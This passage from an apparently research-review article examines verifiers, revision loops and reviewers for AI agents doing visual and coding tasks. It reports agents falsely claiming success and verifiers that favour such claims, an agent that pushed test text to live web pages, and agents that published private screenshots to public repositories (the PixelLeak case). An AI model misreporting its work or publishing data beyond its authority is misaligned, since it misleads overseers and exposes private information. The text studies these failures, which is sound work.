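Extra computation helped the newer verifiers little. Sun and colleagues found that more thinking gained the weakest model tested a few points and the strongest almost nothing. A majority vote among three top models beat the best single model by about one point, although at least one model in the full pool was right on 99% of runs. The models tend to fail on the same runs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of text-only judges voting together. Jain and colleagues had more success with a minority veto. A majority vote of their 14 models rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments, whereas letting any four models reject a comment caught 30.9%.

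### Possible causes

Poor perception explains some false acceptances. In Andrade and colleagues' examples, verifiers miscounted objects in a picture or missed which small button the agent had clicked, and self-grounded verification did not fix these errors. Poor perception can't explain the blanket example, because the verifier had described the fault correctly.

Andrade and colleagues suggest that models have the information needed to recognize a successful run but fail to use it when judging a run. The two-call experiment supports this, because the same model judged better after first writing that information down. Advani's tests of text-based agents also support it, because giving the verifiers the full specification of the correct result hardly changed how well they distinguished true from false success. For Claude Sonnet, Advani measured 0.640 without the specification and 0.632 with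 it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Another plausible explanation is that training on human ratings teaches models to please people, and so to agree with them. The experiments don't isolate the effect of that training because they tested finished models.

Sun and colleagues attribute verifiers' leniency to the agent's own account of its work. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions from the record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the verifiers received moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, no more than when verifiers were asked the same question twice. Verifiers evidently rely on the text far more than on the images. But since accuracy fell without the text, the text helped overall, and this test alone doesn't show that it causes leniency.

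Advani found that verifiers rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than runs in which it claimed success, regardless of the actual outcome. An agent that falsely claims success therefore gets a better verdict than one that honestly reports failure. However, the verifiers also did badly on tasks where agents left no closing message, and Andrade and colleagues' verifiers were lenient even though they never received the agent's reasoning. A persuasive account probably makes the bias worse but is not its only source.

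Finally, the verifier may be too weak or too similar to the agent. Gemini 2.0 caught only 28% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 caught 47% of the failures of an agent built on the same model and 63% of those of an agent built on Gemini 2.0, although a weaker agent's failures may be more obvious. In text-only problems, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models accept more wrong answers when the answers resemble their own. A verifier from a different model family can still miss many failures. GPT-4.1 caught 52% of the failures on the VisualWebArena runs where Gemini 2.5 caught 47%.

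### What stricter judging gains and costs

Any verifier can catch more failures by rejecting more work. On VisualWebArena, self-grounded verification raised the true negative rate by 24 points and lowered the true positive rate by only 6. Some of that 6-point drop came from correct rejections, because the scripts had passed agents that bought the first search result without checking that it was the cheapest.

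Other attempts to reduce false acceptance have rejected more correct results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a verifier for robot videos. After researchers optimized its instruction, its false acceptance rate fell from 26.1% to zero, but it accepted only 68.8% of successes. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compares two ways of checking web tasks from records of the state before and after each task. A model that judged each case directly accepted 31.7% of failures and 98.6% of successes. Programs that a model wrote to check the cases accepted 3.5% of failures and 77.8% of successes.

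A newer model can also accept fewer wrong results but reject more correct ones. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), switching one verifier to GPT-5.4 removed about 27 false acceptances per pass through the test set and added about 238 false rejections. In one batch of 222 checking programs from *VerifierBench* (2026), about a third rejected every case they received, right or wrong, and these produced over 93% of the batch's false rejections.

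The harm from a false rejection depends on what the harness does next. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a verifier that could only block finished work, using text-based agents on customer-service tasks for a shop. The verifier blocked 83 of 137 faulty runs, but also 16 of 92 correct ones, whose results were lost. The blocking cut the share of runs that ended in a false report of success from 57% to 21%, but the agents completed no more tasks correctly.

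Andrade and colleagues instead sent rejected work back to the agent with written feedback. On VisualWebArena, the agent completed 45% of tasks alone, 46% with the ordinary verifier and 54% with self-grounded verification. On OSWorld, where the verifier checked progress every five steps, it completed 22%, 24% and 27%. The increase from 24% to 27% on OSWorld amounts to about ten tasks, so it is much weaker evidence than the gain on VisualWebArena.

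The ordinary verifier helped so little because it approved faulty work in 30% of the VisualWebArena tasks, which left the agent no reason to continue. With self-grounded verification, correct rejections led to a repair in about 10% of tasks. This verifier also wrongly rejected finished work in 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts that rejections cause, since the agent used 2.2 times as many tokens with self-grounded verification as it did alone, and 1.5 times as many with the ordinary verifier.

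In one of the spoiled runs, the agent first found a correct answer, since the task accepted a result from either Ohio or Pennsylvania. But the verifier required the cheapest option across both states, and the agent ran out of steps while trying to get back to the Ohio listings.

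## Turning criticism into corrections and knowing when to stop

After a verifier rejects a piece of work, the generator has to produce a better version, and the harness has to determine when to stop the revisions. Reux and colleagues, who devised the shark example, tested both steps on 100 editing tasks, each consisting of a TikZ drawing and a written instruction to change something in it.

### One hundred edits

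Gemini-3-Flash made about 75 of the 100 edits perfectly at the first attempt. Qwen3-VL-30B, a much weaker open model, managed 20 to 24. The researchers combined these two generators with different verifiers to make 20 pairs, and ran each pair three times on every edit. The algorithm was the same each time:

1. The renderer draws the original picture.
2. The generator edits the code as instructed.
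3. The renderer draws the edited picture.
4. The verifier receives the instruction along with the code before and after the edit, the two pictures, or both. It returns a comment and a score from 0 to 1.
5. The harness records the code, the picture and the score.
6. If the score is 1, the run ends. Otherwise the generator receives the comment and the score, edits its code again, and the run goes back to step 3.

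A run records the first edit and at most four revisions. Only the verifier receives the images, so they can help the generator only through the verifier's comment or score.

Eight people rated how well each edit was applied, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (perfectly). Many of the 15,345 recorded versions were duplicates, so the ratings cover about 3,900 distinct ones. The ratings measure how well the edits worked, and nobody counted false statements to the user.

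Two of the verifiers were controls. One always replied that the edit had not been applied and asked for it again, whatever the picture looked like. This reply contains no information about the work, so any improvement comes from having another attempt. The other used CLIP, a model that can measure how similar two images are, to compare each new picture with pictures that people had already rated as perfect. It returned a score without a comment, so it shows how much a loop gains from stopping at the right moment. Users could not run this control in practice because it needs correct answers in advance.

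Qwen gained 11 to 20 perfect edits when it received comments, according to the paper's abstract. In the detailed results, it finished with 33 to 36 perfect edits when Gemini was the verifier, compared with 28 to 30 under the control that always asked again. Roughly half of the improvement therefore required no information about the drawing. When Qwen checked its own work, it did about as well as with this control, so its own comments seem to have added little.

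The pictures don't explain the other half of the gain either, because Gemini's verification helped Qwen, the weaker model, at least as much when Gemini saw only the code as when it saw only the pictures. Qwen gained 16 or 17 perfect edits when Gemini had the code, with or without the pictures, and about 11 when Gemini had the pictures alone.

This is surprising because the code-only verifier was the worse judge. Only 53% of the Qwen edits it scored as perfect were actually perfect, compared with 67% for the picture-only verifier. The code-only verifier's comments may have made up for this by referring to parts of the code, which a generator can use more directly than a description of a picture. More elaborate verifiers, which wrote programs to measure the picture or split the instruction into separate properties, did no better than a single request to Gemini.

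Gemini had much less to gain from comments. With an ordinary verifier, it made at most 2 more perfect edits (the abstract says 5), and that was when the verifier checked the pictures without the code. The control that always asked again lowered Gemini's total because it kept sending back edits that were already right. But the control that recognised correct pictures raised the total to 85.

That control gave no advice, so Gemini could already make about ten more of the edits if the loop kept trying and then stopped in time. The ordinary verifiers often stopped too soon, which is another case of agreement bias. A perfect score ends the run, but between 24% and 32% of the Gemini edits that the picture-only and code-only verifiers scored as perfect were not perfect. Qwen gained little from accurate stopping, probably because it had fewer correct edits to preserve and needed advice to make the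 rest.

### What makes a comment useful

Reux and colleagues also read 138 randomly chosen revisions alongside the comments that prompted them. The comments that led to a perfect edit had most or all of four qualities. The last column of the table illustrates these qualities with the example of a shark that still has its teeth but is now missing its fins.

| Quality | Meaning | A comment that lacks it |
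|---|---|---|
| Precise | It says exactly what is wrong and where | "Some details look off" |
| Actionable | It says what to change | "The mouth is a problem" |
| Complete | It covers every fault that needs fixing | "Put the fins back", with no mention of the teeth |
| Tied to the instruction | It keeps to what the user asked for | "Make the water a brighter blue" |

The paper's conclusion that only comments with these qualities lead to perfect edits is too strong, because Qwen made several perfect edits in response to a fixed sentence that was neither precise nor complete. The researchers also didn't vary the qualities one at a time, so the list describes successful comments but doesn't show how much each quality matters.

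Some comments were wrong because the verifier had misunderstood the instruction or hallucinated details in the instruction or the picture. For example, if the verifier hallucinates that the shark has lost an eye, a generator that follows its comment may draw a second eye on a correct shark, and the next round starts with that error.

Correct comments also often failed to improve the drawing. The generator ignored some and applied others only in part. Sometimes it reformatted the code, added notes to it or moved the whole drawing without fixing anything. Most revisions left the quality unchanged, mainly because Qwen could not carry out the advice.

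In *RSIGame*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) directly measured unsupported criticism. Their agents build a video game, play it, look for problems and revise the code. When a critic could propose any improvement, evidence from the game supported 58.6% of its proposals, leaving 1.93 unsupported proposals per round. When the system had to ground each proposal in evidence before editing, the supported share rose to 72.3% and unsupported proposals fell to 0.50 per round.

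The stricter process probably also lost some good ideas. If the percentages cover all proposals together, supported proposals fell from about 2.7 to 1.3 per round. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage a false criticism does.

Wu and colleagues also replayed the game after each edit. In 48 rounds, this caught 76.2% of the edits that failed and passed 92.6% of those that worked. Checking only that the game still compiled caught none of the failures.

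A generator may not use an image even when it receives one directly. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to draw a box around an object named in a phrase, look at the box on the picture, and correct it. In one test, they secretly replaced the model's box with the correct one before it looked. If the model was using the image, its next box should have been almost perfect, but the average overlap with the correct box rose only from 0.67 to 0.68 (1 is a perfect match).

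### When another round helps

A simple model helps to explain why the same loop can help Qwen and do little for Gemini. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let

- p be the share of the work that is already right
- q be the chance that the verifier detects a wrong result
- s be the chance that the generator then repairs it
- r be the chance that the verifier rejects a right result
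- d be the chance that the generator then damages it

One round of checking and revising repairs (1 − p)qs of the work and damages prd of it, so it helps when

(1 − p)qs > prd

Suppose q is 0.5, s is 0.3, and r and d are both 0.2. If 22% of the work is right at the start, a round repairs 11.7% of all the work and damages 0.9%, a gain of about 11 points. If 75% is right, the round repairs 3.8% and damages 3%, a gain of less than one point. The second gain is smaller because there is less to repair and more to damage, although the verifier and generator are no worse. With these numbers, a round damages more than it repairs once more than about 79% of the work is right.

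The model also accounts for the two controls. A verifier that always asks again has q and r equal to 1. Its reply gives no guidance, so we assume the repair rate drops to 10%. The share of right work then rises by about 3 points in a round if it starts at 22%, and falls by 12.5 points if it starts at 75%. This matches the direction of the results for Qwen and Gemini. A verifier that always judges correctly has q = 1 and r = 0, so it can't cause damage. Even a repair rate of 12% would raise the share of right work from 75% to 85% in four revisions.

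Wrongly accepted work becomes a bigger problem over several rounds, because in Reux and colleagues' algorithm an accepted edit leaves the loop and the generator can't fix it later. With the original numbers and a start of 22%, four revisions would add about 11, 4, 1 and 0.5 points, ending at 38%. With a start of 75%, they would end just below 78%. Both figures are close to what Qwen and Gemini achieved, but the match doesn't confirm the model, because nobody measured the four rates.

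The outcome would be different if the loop revisited every version, including those it had accepted. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula for this case, in which the chance of a right answer moves towards a fixed level, whatever it was at the start. That level depends on how often the model fixes wrong answers and keeps right ones. In the notation used here, it is qs / (qs + rd), or 79%, the same as the break-even point. The loop would therefore improve work that starts below this level and worsen work that starts above it.

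Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives a version of the break-even rule that researchers can apply without knowing all four rates. It uses the share of wrong results that a step corrects, c, and the share of right results that it corrupts, γ. These correspond to qs and rd. The step helps when

c > γ × p / (1 − p)

If 75% of the initial answers are right, the correction rate has to be more than 3 times the corruption rate to raise accuracy. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times as high. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 mathematics questions, the first review left it with 8 fewer right answers. Reitich points out that it had only 9 wrong answers to fix, so between 8 and 17 right answers must have become wrong. We can't tell from the totals how good it was at fixing errors.

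These rates vary with the setup, even for the same model. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when given only the program and 100 when also given material written by another model. Extra information can raise the corruption rate, and a screenshot or a long critique might have the same effect.

The repair rate is also likely to change as generators improve. In text-only mathematics, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% for the stronger DeepSeek model. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. If the same holds for visual work, a stronger generator would have fewer errors to fix but be less likely to fix each one.

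A generator can also revise too readily. Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to reconsider its clues in a word game, changed them in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar loss on reasoning problems to models that recognized correct answers poorly and kept revising them until they were wrong.

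### Keeping the best version so far

If the harness saves every version, it doesn't have to end with a bad revision. The difficulty is choosing the best version without knowing the right answer. Tripathy and Krishnan's model drew three boxes for each of 505 test pictures. The table shows the share of boxes that overlapped enough with the correct one, after supervised training and then after further training with reinforcement learning.

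| Which box counts | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The best one, chosen with the correct answer | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| The first | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| The one the model was most confident in | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| The last | 64.0% | 73.9% |

Using the correct answer to choose the box makes the loop look useful, but every rule that a real system could apply did worse than keeping the first box. The model's confidence was a poor guide because it correlated only weakly (about 0.22) with how well the box fitted. Tripathy and Krishnan had reported the 82.0% as a success in an earlier version of the paper. The result comes from one small model with two revisions, so it mainly shows that the selection rule needs testing along with the loop.

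*MatLoom* (2026), which writes programs for surface materials from text descriptions, had mixed results. On an automatic measure of how well the image matched the text, the selected version beat the last revision in 42.1% of 423 cases and lost in 32.4%. But the average score from a model acting as judge fell by about one point. RILA's return to its best version worked better, although it relied on a reference video.

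In *WebGen-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested both undoing and selection on 101 websites that agents built from written instructions. They started with an agent that received only error messages, then added one feature at a time.

| Version | Accuracy on functional tests | Appearance score |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 45.9% | 3.0 |
| With screenshots | 46.6% | 3.6 |
| With an agent that tries out the site | 49.9% | 3.4 |
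| With backtracking | 51.2% | 3.7 |
| With a final choice of the best version | 52.6% | 3.8 |

Screenshots mostly improved appearance, as in the other web studies. Adding an agent that tried out the site improved accuracy but made the pages look slightly worse, probably because some functional repairs spoiled the layout. Backtracking and selection more than made up for this loss in appearance. After five failed steps in a row, the system returned to the best earlier version. At the end, it chose the version with the highest functional score, using the appearance score to break ties.

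These two safeguards improved accuracy only slightly, by 1.3 and 1.4 points. Those gains may also be slightly inflated, because the same vision model helped test the sites both during development and in the final evaluation. The improvement in appearance is more convincing because a different model scored it.

In RSIGame, a monitor compares each new version of the game with the best one so far and keeps the better one. The monitor has no access to the benchmark's scores, so the same judge does not both choose and grade the versions. On 40 games, the version it kept was usually close to the best the agents produced. After several comparisons in a row without improvement, the system stops or starts again from the best version with new guidance.

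Going back to an earlier version also throws away any good changes made since. *ParticleGen* (2026), a system for visual effects such as smoke and sparks, avoids this by attaching a purpose to each part of an edit. If a part doesn't achieve its purpose, the system undoes that part and keeps the rest. For the shark, it could restore the deleted fins without restoring the teeth. EASEL's main painting task had no such remedy, and several models kept making their pictures worse after the peak.

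*3DCodeVerse* (2026) combines several of these safeguards for 3D objects written as code. Each round assigns at most six repairs. Faults a program has measured come first, then required features the system hasn't yet confirmed, then the visual judge's suggestions, which are the only items that can be dropped for lack of room. The loop ends after four rounds or 60 minutes, or sooner if nothing remains to fix or a round leaves the code unchanged.

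The system then returns the version with the highest score. If the top two scores are within 0.03 of each other, a vision model can compare the two images directly. The system returns the runner-up only if the model chooses it in both presentation orders, which guards against order bias.

### How many rounds to allow

Most studies find that early rounds help most. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports that agents had solved about 62% of visual reasoning tasks after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. These figures count a task as solved once any attempt succeeds, so they cannot fall even if a later attempt spoils a correct answer.

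*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* examined program repair without images and found that 53% of the total improvement came from the first retry. Among the programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed exactly the same for ten attempts. Giving the model the full history of its revisions raised this share to about 49% and didn't help more programs recover. An unchanged program is therefore a useful signal to stop, or at least to start again from scratch, and it is easy to detect.

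A single round without progress is a weaker signal to stop. In *GameAnything* (2026), agents built playable games and revised them. In the first round, Qwen3.8-Flash gained only 0.8 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1.1 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. After three rounds, their total gains were 14.8 and 7.6 points. Stopping after the first round would have missed most of this improvement, which is a reason to wait for several rounds without progress, as RSIGame does.

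Even a successful loop may not be worth its cost. After three rounds, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 59.1 at $1.72 per game, about the same as a first attempt by Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 59.2 at $1.84. But Qwen3.8-Flash reached only 50.0 after three rounds at $1.90, below DeepSeek's first attempt, which scored 51.4 at $0.26.

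## Who should inspect the result, and when

In most of the loops above, the harness inspected every new version, but coding agents in practical use often decide for themselves when to look. Developers can tell the agent at the start to check its work, remind it after edits, reopen the task when it reports that it is done, or pass the work to a separate verifier. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these four arrangements, first on coding tasks and then on visual ones.

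### Four arrangements in 17 designs

| Arrangement | Designs | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | 2 | Tells the agent to run its work, look at anything visual and fix what is wrong |
| Reminder | 3 | Sends a similar message after each edit, or every third turn after the first edit, at most four times |
| Completion gate | 8 | Reopens the task once when the agent tries to stop, and asks it to reread its changes, run them or keep working |
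| Separate review | 4 | Has another model test the work, then returns any objections for one revision |

Under the first three arrangements, the agent checked its own work. In a separate review, Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model that can read images, was always the verifier, whichever model had done the work. It started with a fresh context containing the task and the agent's changes. In two of the designs, it also received the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It could run the work in the agent's sandbox but was not allowed to change it.

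Reminders seemed worth trying because the agents rarely ran a check straight after an edit. In Terminal-Bench runs without any added verification, only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns, depending on the model, were followed by a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. These figures understate how much of their work the agents checked, since an agent that makes ten edits in a row and then tests everything would score 10%. When a reminder that looked like a user's message followed an edit, the agents ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time.

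### Results on code

The coding tests used 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work such as setting up a web server, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, which covers fixing bugs in real software. Seven models from Chinese developers attempted each task three times. Without added verification, they solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table gives the range of average gains, in percentage points, and the cost relative to a run without added verification.

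| Arrangement | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminder | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Completion gate | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76× | up to 1.56× |
| Separate review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

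Separate review did best on average, but results for individual models varied widely. With one review design, Qwen3.7-Max gained 19.0 points on Terminal-Bench and none on SWE-bench, while Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and gained 17.2 on SWE-bench.

The best completion gate nearly matched separate review on SWE-bench. It sent the agent a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, but no check had taken place, and the message was the same whatever the state of the work. Just making the agent continue improved results somewhat, as it did with the verifier in the TikZ experiments that always requested another attempt. After such a rejection, the median run continued for another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model, which explains the cost.

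One Terminal-Bench task shows how an agent's own tests can miss a fault. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. Its pattern worked only if the date came after the address. The pattern passed all 39 of the agent's own tests but failed the benchmark's test. In another run, the separate reviewer tried a line with the date first, and the agent repaired the pattern. In a third run, a completion gate led MiniMax to find the same fault by itself, so catching it did not require a second model.

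Checking also fails when the agent checks the wrong thing. Kimi-K2.7-Code had to fix a document's line breaks by swapping words for permitted synonyms. After a reminder, it confirmed that the document compiled cleanly but overlooked substitutions that the task did not allow. Checking can also damage work that was already correct. When the same model was asked to recheck a working web deployment, it pushed test text to the live pages, left it there and failed the task. This is a practical reason to keep a reviewer from changing the work.

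### Eighteen visual tasks

Zhang and colleagues made VisualBench, a set of 18 visual tasks that include a brick-breaking game, a spreadsheet, a cloth simulation and an animated concert poster. Members of a company's internal data team compared pairs of results from the same model on the same task, one produced with a verification design and one without, and didn't know which was which. They followed a short list of steps, such as reloading a task board to see whether its cards were still there, and then chose the better version, a tie or "both fail".

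Net preference is the share of comparisons that a design won minus the share it lost. A design that won 45% and lost 25% would score +20. The last column below averages the published figures for all seven models except Qwen3.8-Max.

| Design | All seven models | Without Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | −3.2 | −3.5 |
| Reminder after edits | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Completion gate | +2.7 | +2.2 |
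| Review of the changes | +21.2 | +11.0 |
| The same, with required viewing | +23.8 | +12.7 |
| Review of the changes and the full record | +13.2 | +3.6 |
| The same, with required viewing | +21.6 | +9.8 |

The instruction, the reminder and the gate all told agents to render anything visual and inspect it, but this evidently did little. Separate review did much better, though one model, Qwen3.8-Max, accounts for about half of the advantage. Its net preferences were +71 to +92 under the four review designs, so its reviewed versions won a large majority of comparisons, but its gains from review on the coding tasks were ordinary. Its unreviewed pages may often have had a serious fault that any outside reviewer would notice, but these figures can't confirm that.

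The benchmark is also small. Each design had at most 252 pairs (18 tasks, seven models, two attempts). If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, the standard error of a net preference near zero would be between 5 and 6 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse the same 18 tasks. The results for instructions, reminders and gates are therefore compatible with no effect. The result for review of the full record without required viewing is also compatible with no effect if Qwen3.8-Max is excluded.

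The benefit of requiring the reviewer to view the rendered result is also uncertain. Required viewing raised the net preference from 21.2 to 23.8 when the reviewer received only the changes, and from 13.2 to 21.6 when the reviewer also received the full record. The 2.6-point gain could easily be chance. The 8.4-point gain is more suggestive, but DeepSeek V4-Flash did worse with required viewing in both cases.

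A reviewer without the viewing tool already reached +21.2. It could still run the work and test its behaviour, which matters in many of the tasks. Most of the measured benefit of separate review therefore did not depend on the reviewer seeing the image. Viewing helped more when the reviewer had also read the agent's own account. Such an account can sway a reviewer, and the image may have helped correct for that, but nobody tested this explanation.

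### What made the reviewer better

The separate reviewer differed from the self-checking agent in several ways at once. It had a fresh context, used a different model, and followed far longer instructions, which required it to list every requirement with a weight, work out the expected answer independently, and accept nothing it had not tested. No design gave those instructions to the agent itself, or had the agent's own model do the review in a fresh context. Required viewing likewise added both a tool and an instruction to use it, so the study can't show how much each change contributed.

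For the models that can't read images, better vision is an unlikely explanation, because they had a tool that rendered their work and returned a description from Qwen3.7-Plus, the same model that served as the reviewer.

Other work suggests that the reviewer's tools and procedure strongly affect the result. *Veritas* (2026) compared verifiers that used the same model in different harnesses. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, their reliability scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. Adding three of Veritas's mechanisms to Claude Code raised its score on Terminal-Bench from 0.238 to 0.586, but lowered it on τ²-bench from 0.726 to 0.688. *VeriHarness* (2026) uses the generator's own model as the verifier. One checker gathers evidence by resolving disagreements between several attempts, and another by challenging points on which the attempts agree. The model then judges that evidence in a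 fresh context. Comparing this design with an outside model on VisualBench would help separate the effect of the fresh context from that of the second model.

It is also unclear how much the reviewer should know about the agent's work. Giving the reviewer the full record of that work helped on Terminal-Bench, gave mixed results on SWE-bench and coincided with lower scores on VisualBench. It also made the review itself 29% to 43% more expensive on the coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer only the task and the changes by default, which seems sensible for visual work.

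### Not viewed, not verified

The designs with required viewing include a useful rule for requirements about things a person would see or hear. The reviewer must render the result and cite what was on the screen, or else mark the requirement "unverified: not viewed", even if the code looks right.

For interactive work, the reviewer has to click and then look again. In the note-taking example, a screenshot of the Save button would not be enough to pass the requirement that the button saves. A false "Saved" message could still mislead the reviewer. For anything that moves by itself, the reviewer takes two images, after waits of 2 and 15 seconds, and fails the work if they are identical. This test would wrongly fail an animation that happened to be at the same point in its loop in both images.

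The rule mainly limits what the reviewer may claim. A reviewer that can't open the page should say so instead of guessing, so that the user knows what remains to be checked. The rule doesn't help the reviewer notice a misaligned button. VisualBench measured which result people preferred, so it can't show whether the rule reduced unsupported claims.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee an inspection, because a model might claim to have viewed a page it never opened. The harness could enforce the rule by marking a visual requirement as met only if its record contains an image taken after the last edit.

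### What current products do

Anthropic and OpenAI both give their coding agents ways to look at rendered pages. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can build an interface from a design, then open it in Chrome through an extension to compare the two. It can also read the browser's error messages and the page's structure. Codex can click, type, take screenshots and check a repair in a browser inside its own app, according to OpenAI's *In-app browser*. The user can also attach a comment to a faulty element on the page to show the agent exactly where the problem is.

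Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to give Claude a check that it can run, such as a test or a screenshot to compare with a design. It describes four ways to apply the check:

- The user asks for it in the prompt.
- The user sets a goal, and a separate evaluator checks after every turn whether the agent has met it.
- A script called a Stop hook runs the check and prevents the agent from finishing until it passes. After eight blocks in a row, Claude Code lets the agent stop anyway.
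- A fresh model tries to refute the result.

The Stop hook resembles the completion gates in Zhang and colleagues' study, but it can run a real test. Those gates asked the agent to check again or rejected its work blindly, so their poor value isn't evidence against the hook. The hook could also enforce the viewing rule.

Anthropic recommends both continuous checking and a final review. Its course page *Give Claude a feedback loop* distinguishes the checks an agent runs throughout a task from a verifier that starts afresh once the agent judges the work done. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that fixing them all leads to needless code. It suggests limiting the reviewer to faults that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

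*Playwright interactive*, a Codex skill file (a set of instructions that agents can load and reuse), asks for a functional test with normal user input, then a separate visual inspection, and then the screenshots needed to support the agent's claims. Anthropic similarly asks for evidence of success, such as test output or a screenshot. Neither source goes as far as treating every requirement that hasn't been checked visually as unverified.

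Warp's *Artifacts in PRs* describes a coding agent that automatically adds its screenshots and recordings to a pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review). By default, the agent adds links that only people with access to the run can open, but a team can choose to display the images in the pull request instead.

### Tokens and time

Images take up space in an agent's context. In a blog post, *Codex CLI with Playwright MCP* (2026), the developer Daniel Vaughan gives a rough estimate that a text description of a page's structure uses a quarter of the tokens that screenshots need, but the description leaves out much of the page's appearance. If a user keeps browser tools switched on in Claude Code, their instructions take up context in every session, even when the agent doesn't use them. Anthropic warns that performance declines as the context fills. A separate reviewer can keep its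 screenshots in its own context and return only its findings.

A cheap reviewer limits the expense. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Qwen3.7-Plus cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.19 per million output tokens, compared with $1.79 and $5.37 for Qwen3.7-Max. More review improved results further on Terminal-Bench, but the agent's revisions became the main expense.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
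|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two reviewers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four reviewers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| Up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Four reviewers cost less than four rounds of review because the agent receives all their objections together and revises once. These prices are for coding tasks, and a reviewer that examines many images would probably cost more.

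Review also needs to happen early enough for the agent to fix what the reviewer finds. On one task, the reviewer correctly found that GLM-5.2's program did not clean up after a cancelled job, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent could fix the problem.

### Thirteen thousand screenshots

Screenshots can also expose private information. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. According to the report, some showed a utility company's billing records, a financial firm's console for moving money, and unreleased features.

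The developers had asked for pull requests to include screenshots from before and after a change. A person could add these through GitHub's website, but agents worked through its command-line program, which could not attach images. Some agents therefore created a public repository, put the screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull request. Around a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At one software company, more than a dozen agents adopted the workaround as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

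Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. It asked the agent to change the colour of a heading in a private Minesweeper game and show the result. The agent reasoned that reviewers could not see images stored in the private repository. It was also trying to keep everything except the page out of that repository, so it created a public one. The agent completed the task and its evidence was genuine. A rule requiring screenshots would not have prevented the leak, and might have encouraged it.

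Companies could easily miss the images. In 93% of cases, they were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's account. Programs that scan code for passwords also generally read text, not images.

The totals need some caution. Heaton (2026) points out in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that Glow sells software for controlling agents and has not published how it found or counted the images. The Hacker News separately found about 130 public repositories created by gitshot and confirmed that the tool makes images public by default. This supports Glow's account of how the images became public but does not confirm its full count.

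On September 1, GitHub added a way to attach images from the command line. This removes the original reason for the workaround, except on the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers. Heaton also recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent can publish anything, and enforcing this through permissions rather than a request in the prompt.

Similar risks arise when an agent uses a signed-in browser. Claude Code's Chrome extension shares the user's logins, and its recordings capture any account details on the screen, so Anthropic tells users to review them before sharing. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* also works with signed-in accounts. OpenAI advises using the in-app browser first for local and public pages, to keep the user's Chrome profile out of the work. However, users can now sign in to websites in that browser too, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in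 browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

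## Agents that operate a screen, and false reports of finished work

An agent that operates someone's browser or desktop changes real accounts and files as it goes, whereas an agent that writes a web page can usually undo a bad edit and render the page again. The agent operating the screen often learns what a click did only from the next screenshot. It also decides when the task is finished and tells the user.

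*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a web-browsing agent receives a screenshot and some information about the page, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and receives a new screenshot. The loop continues until the agent chooses the action that declares the task complete. In one measurement of the system, runs averaged 13.2 steps.

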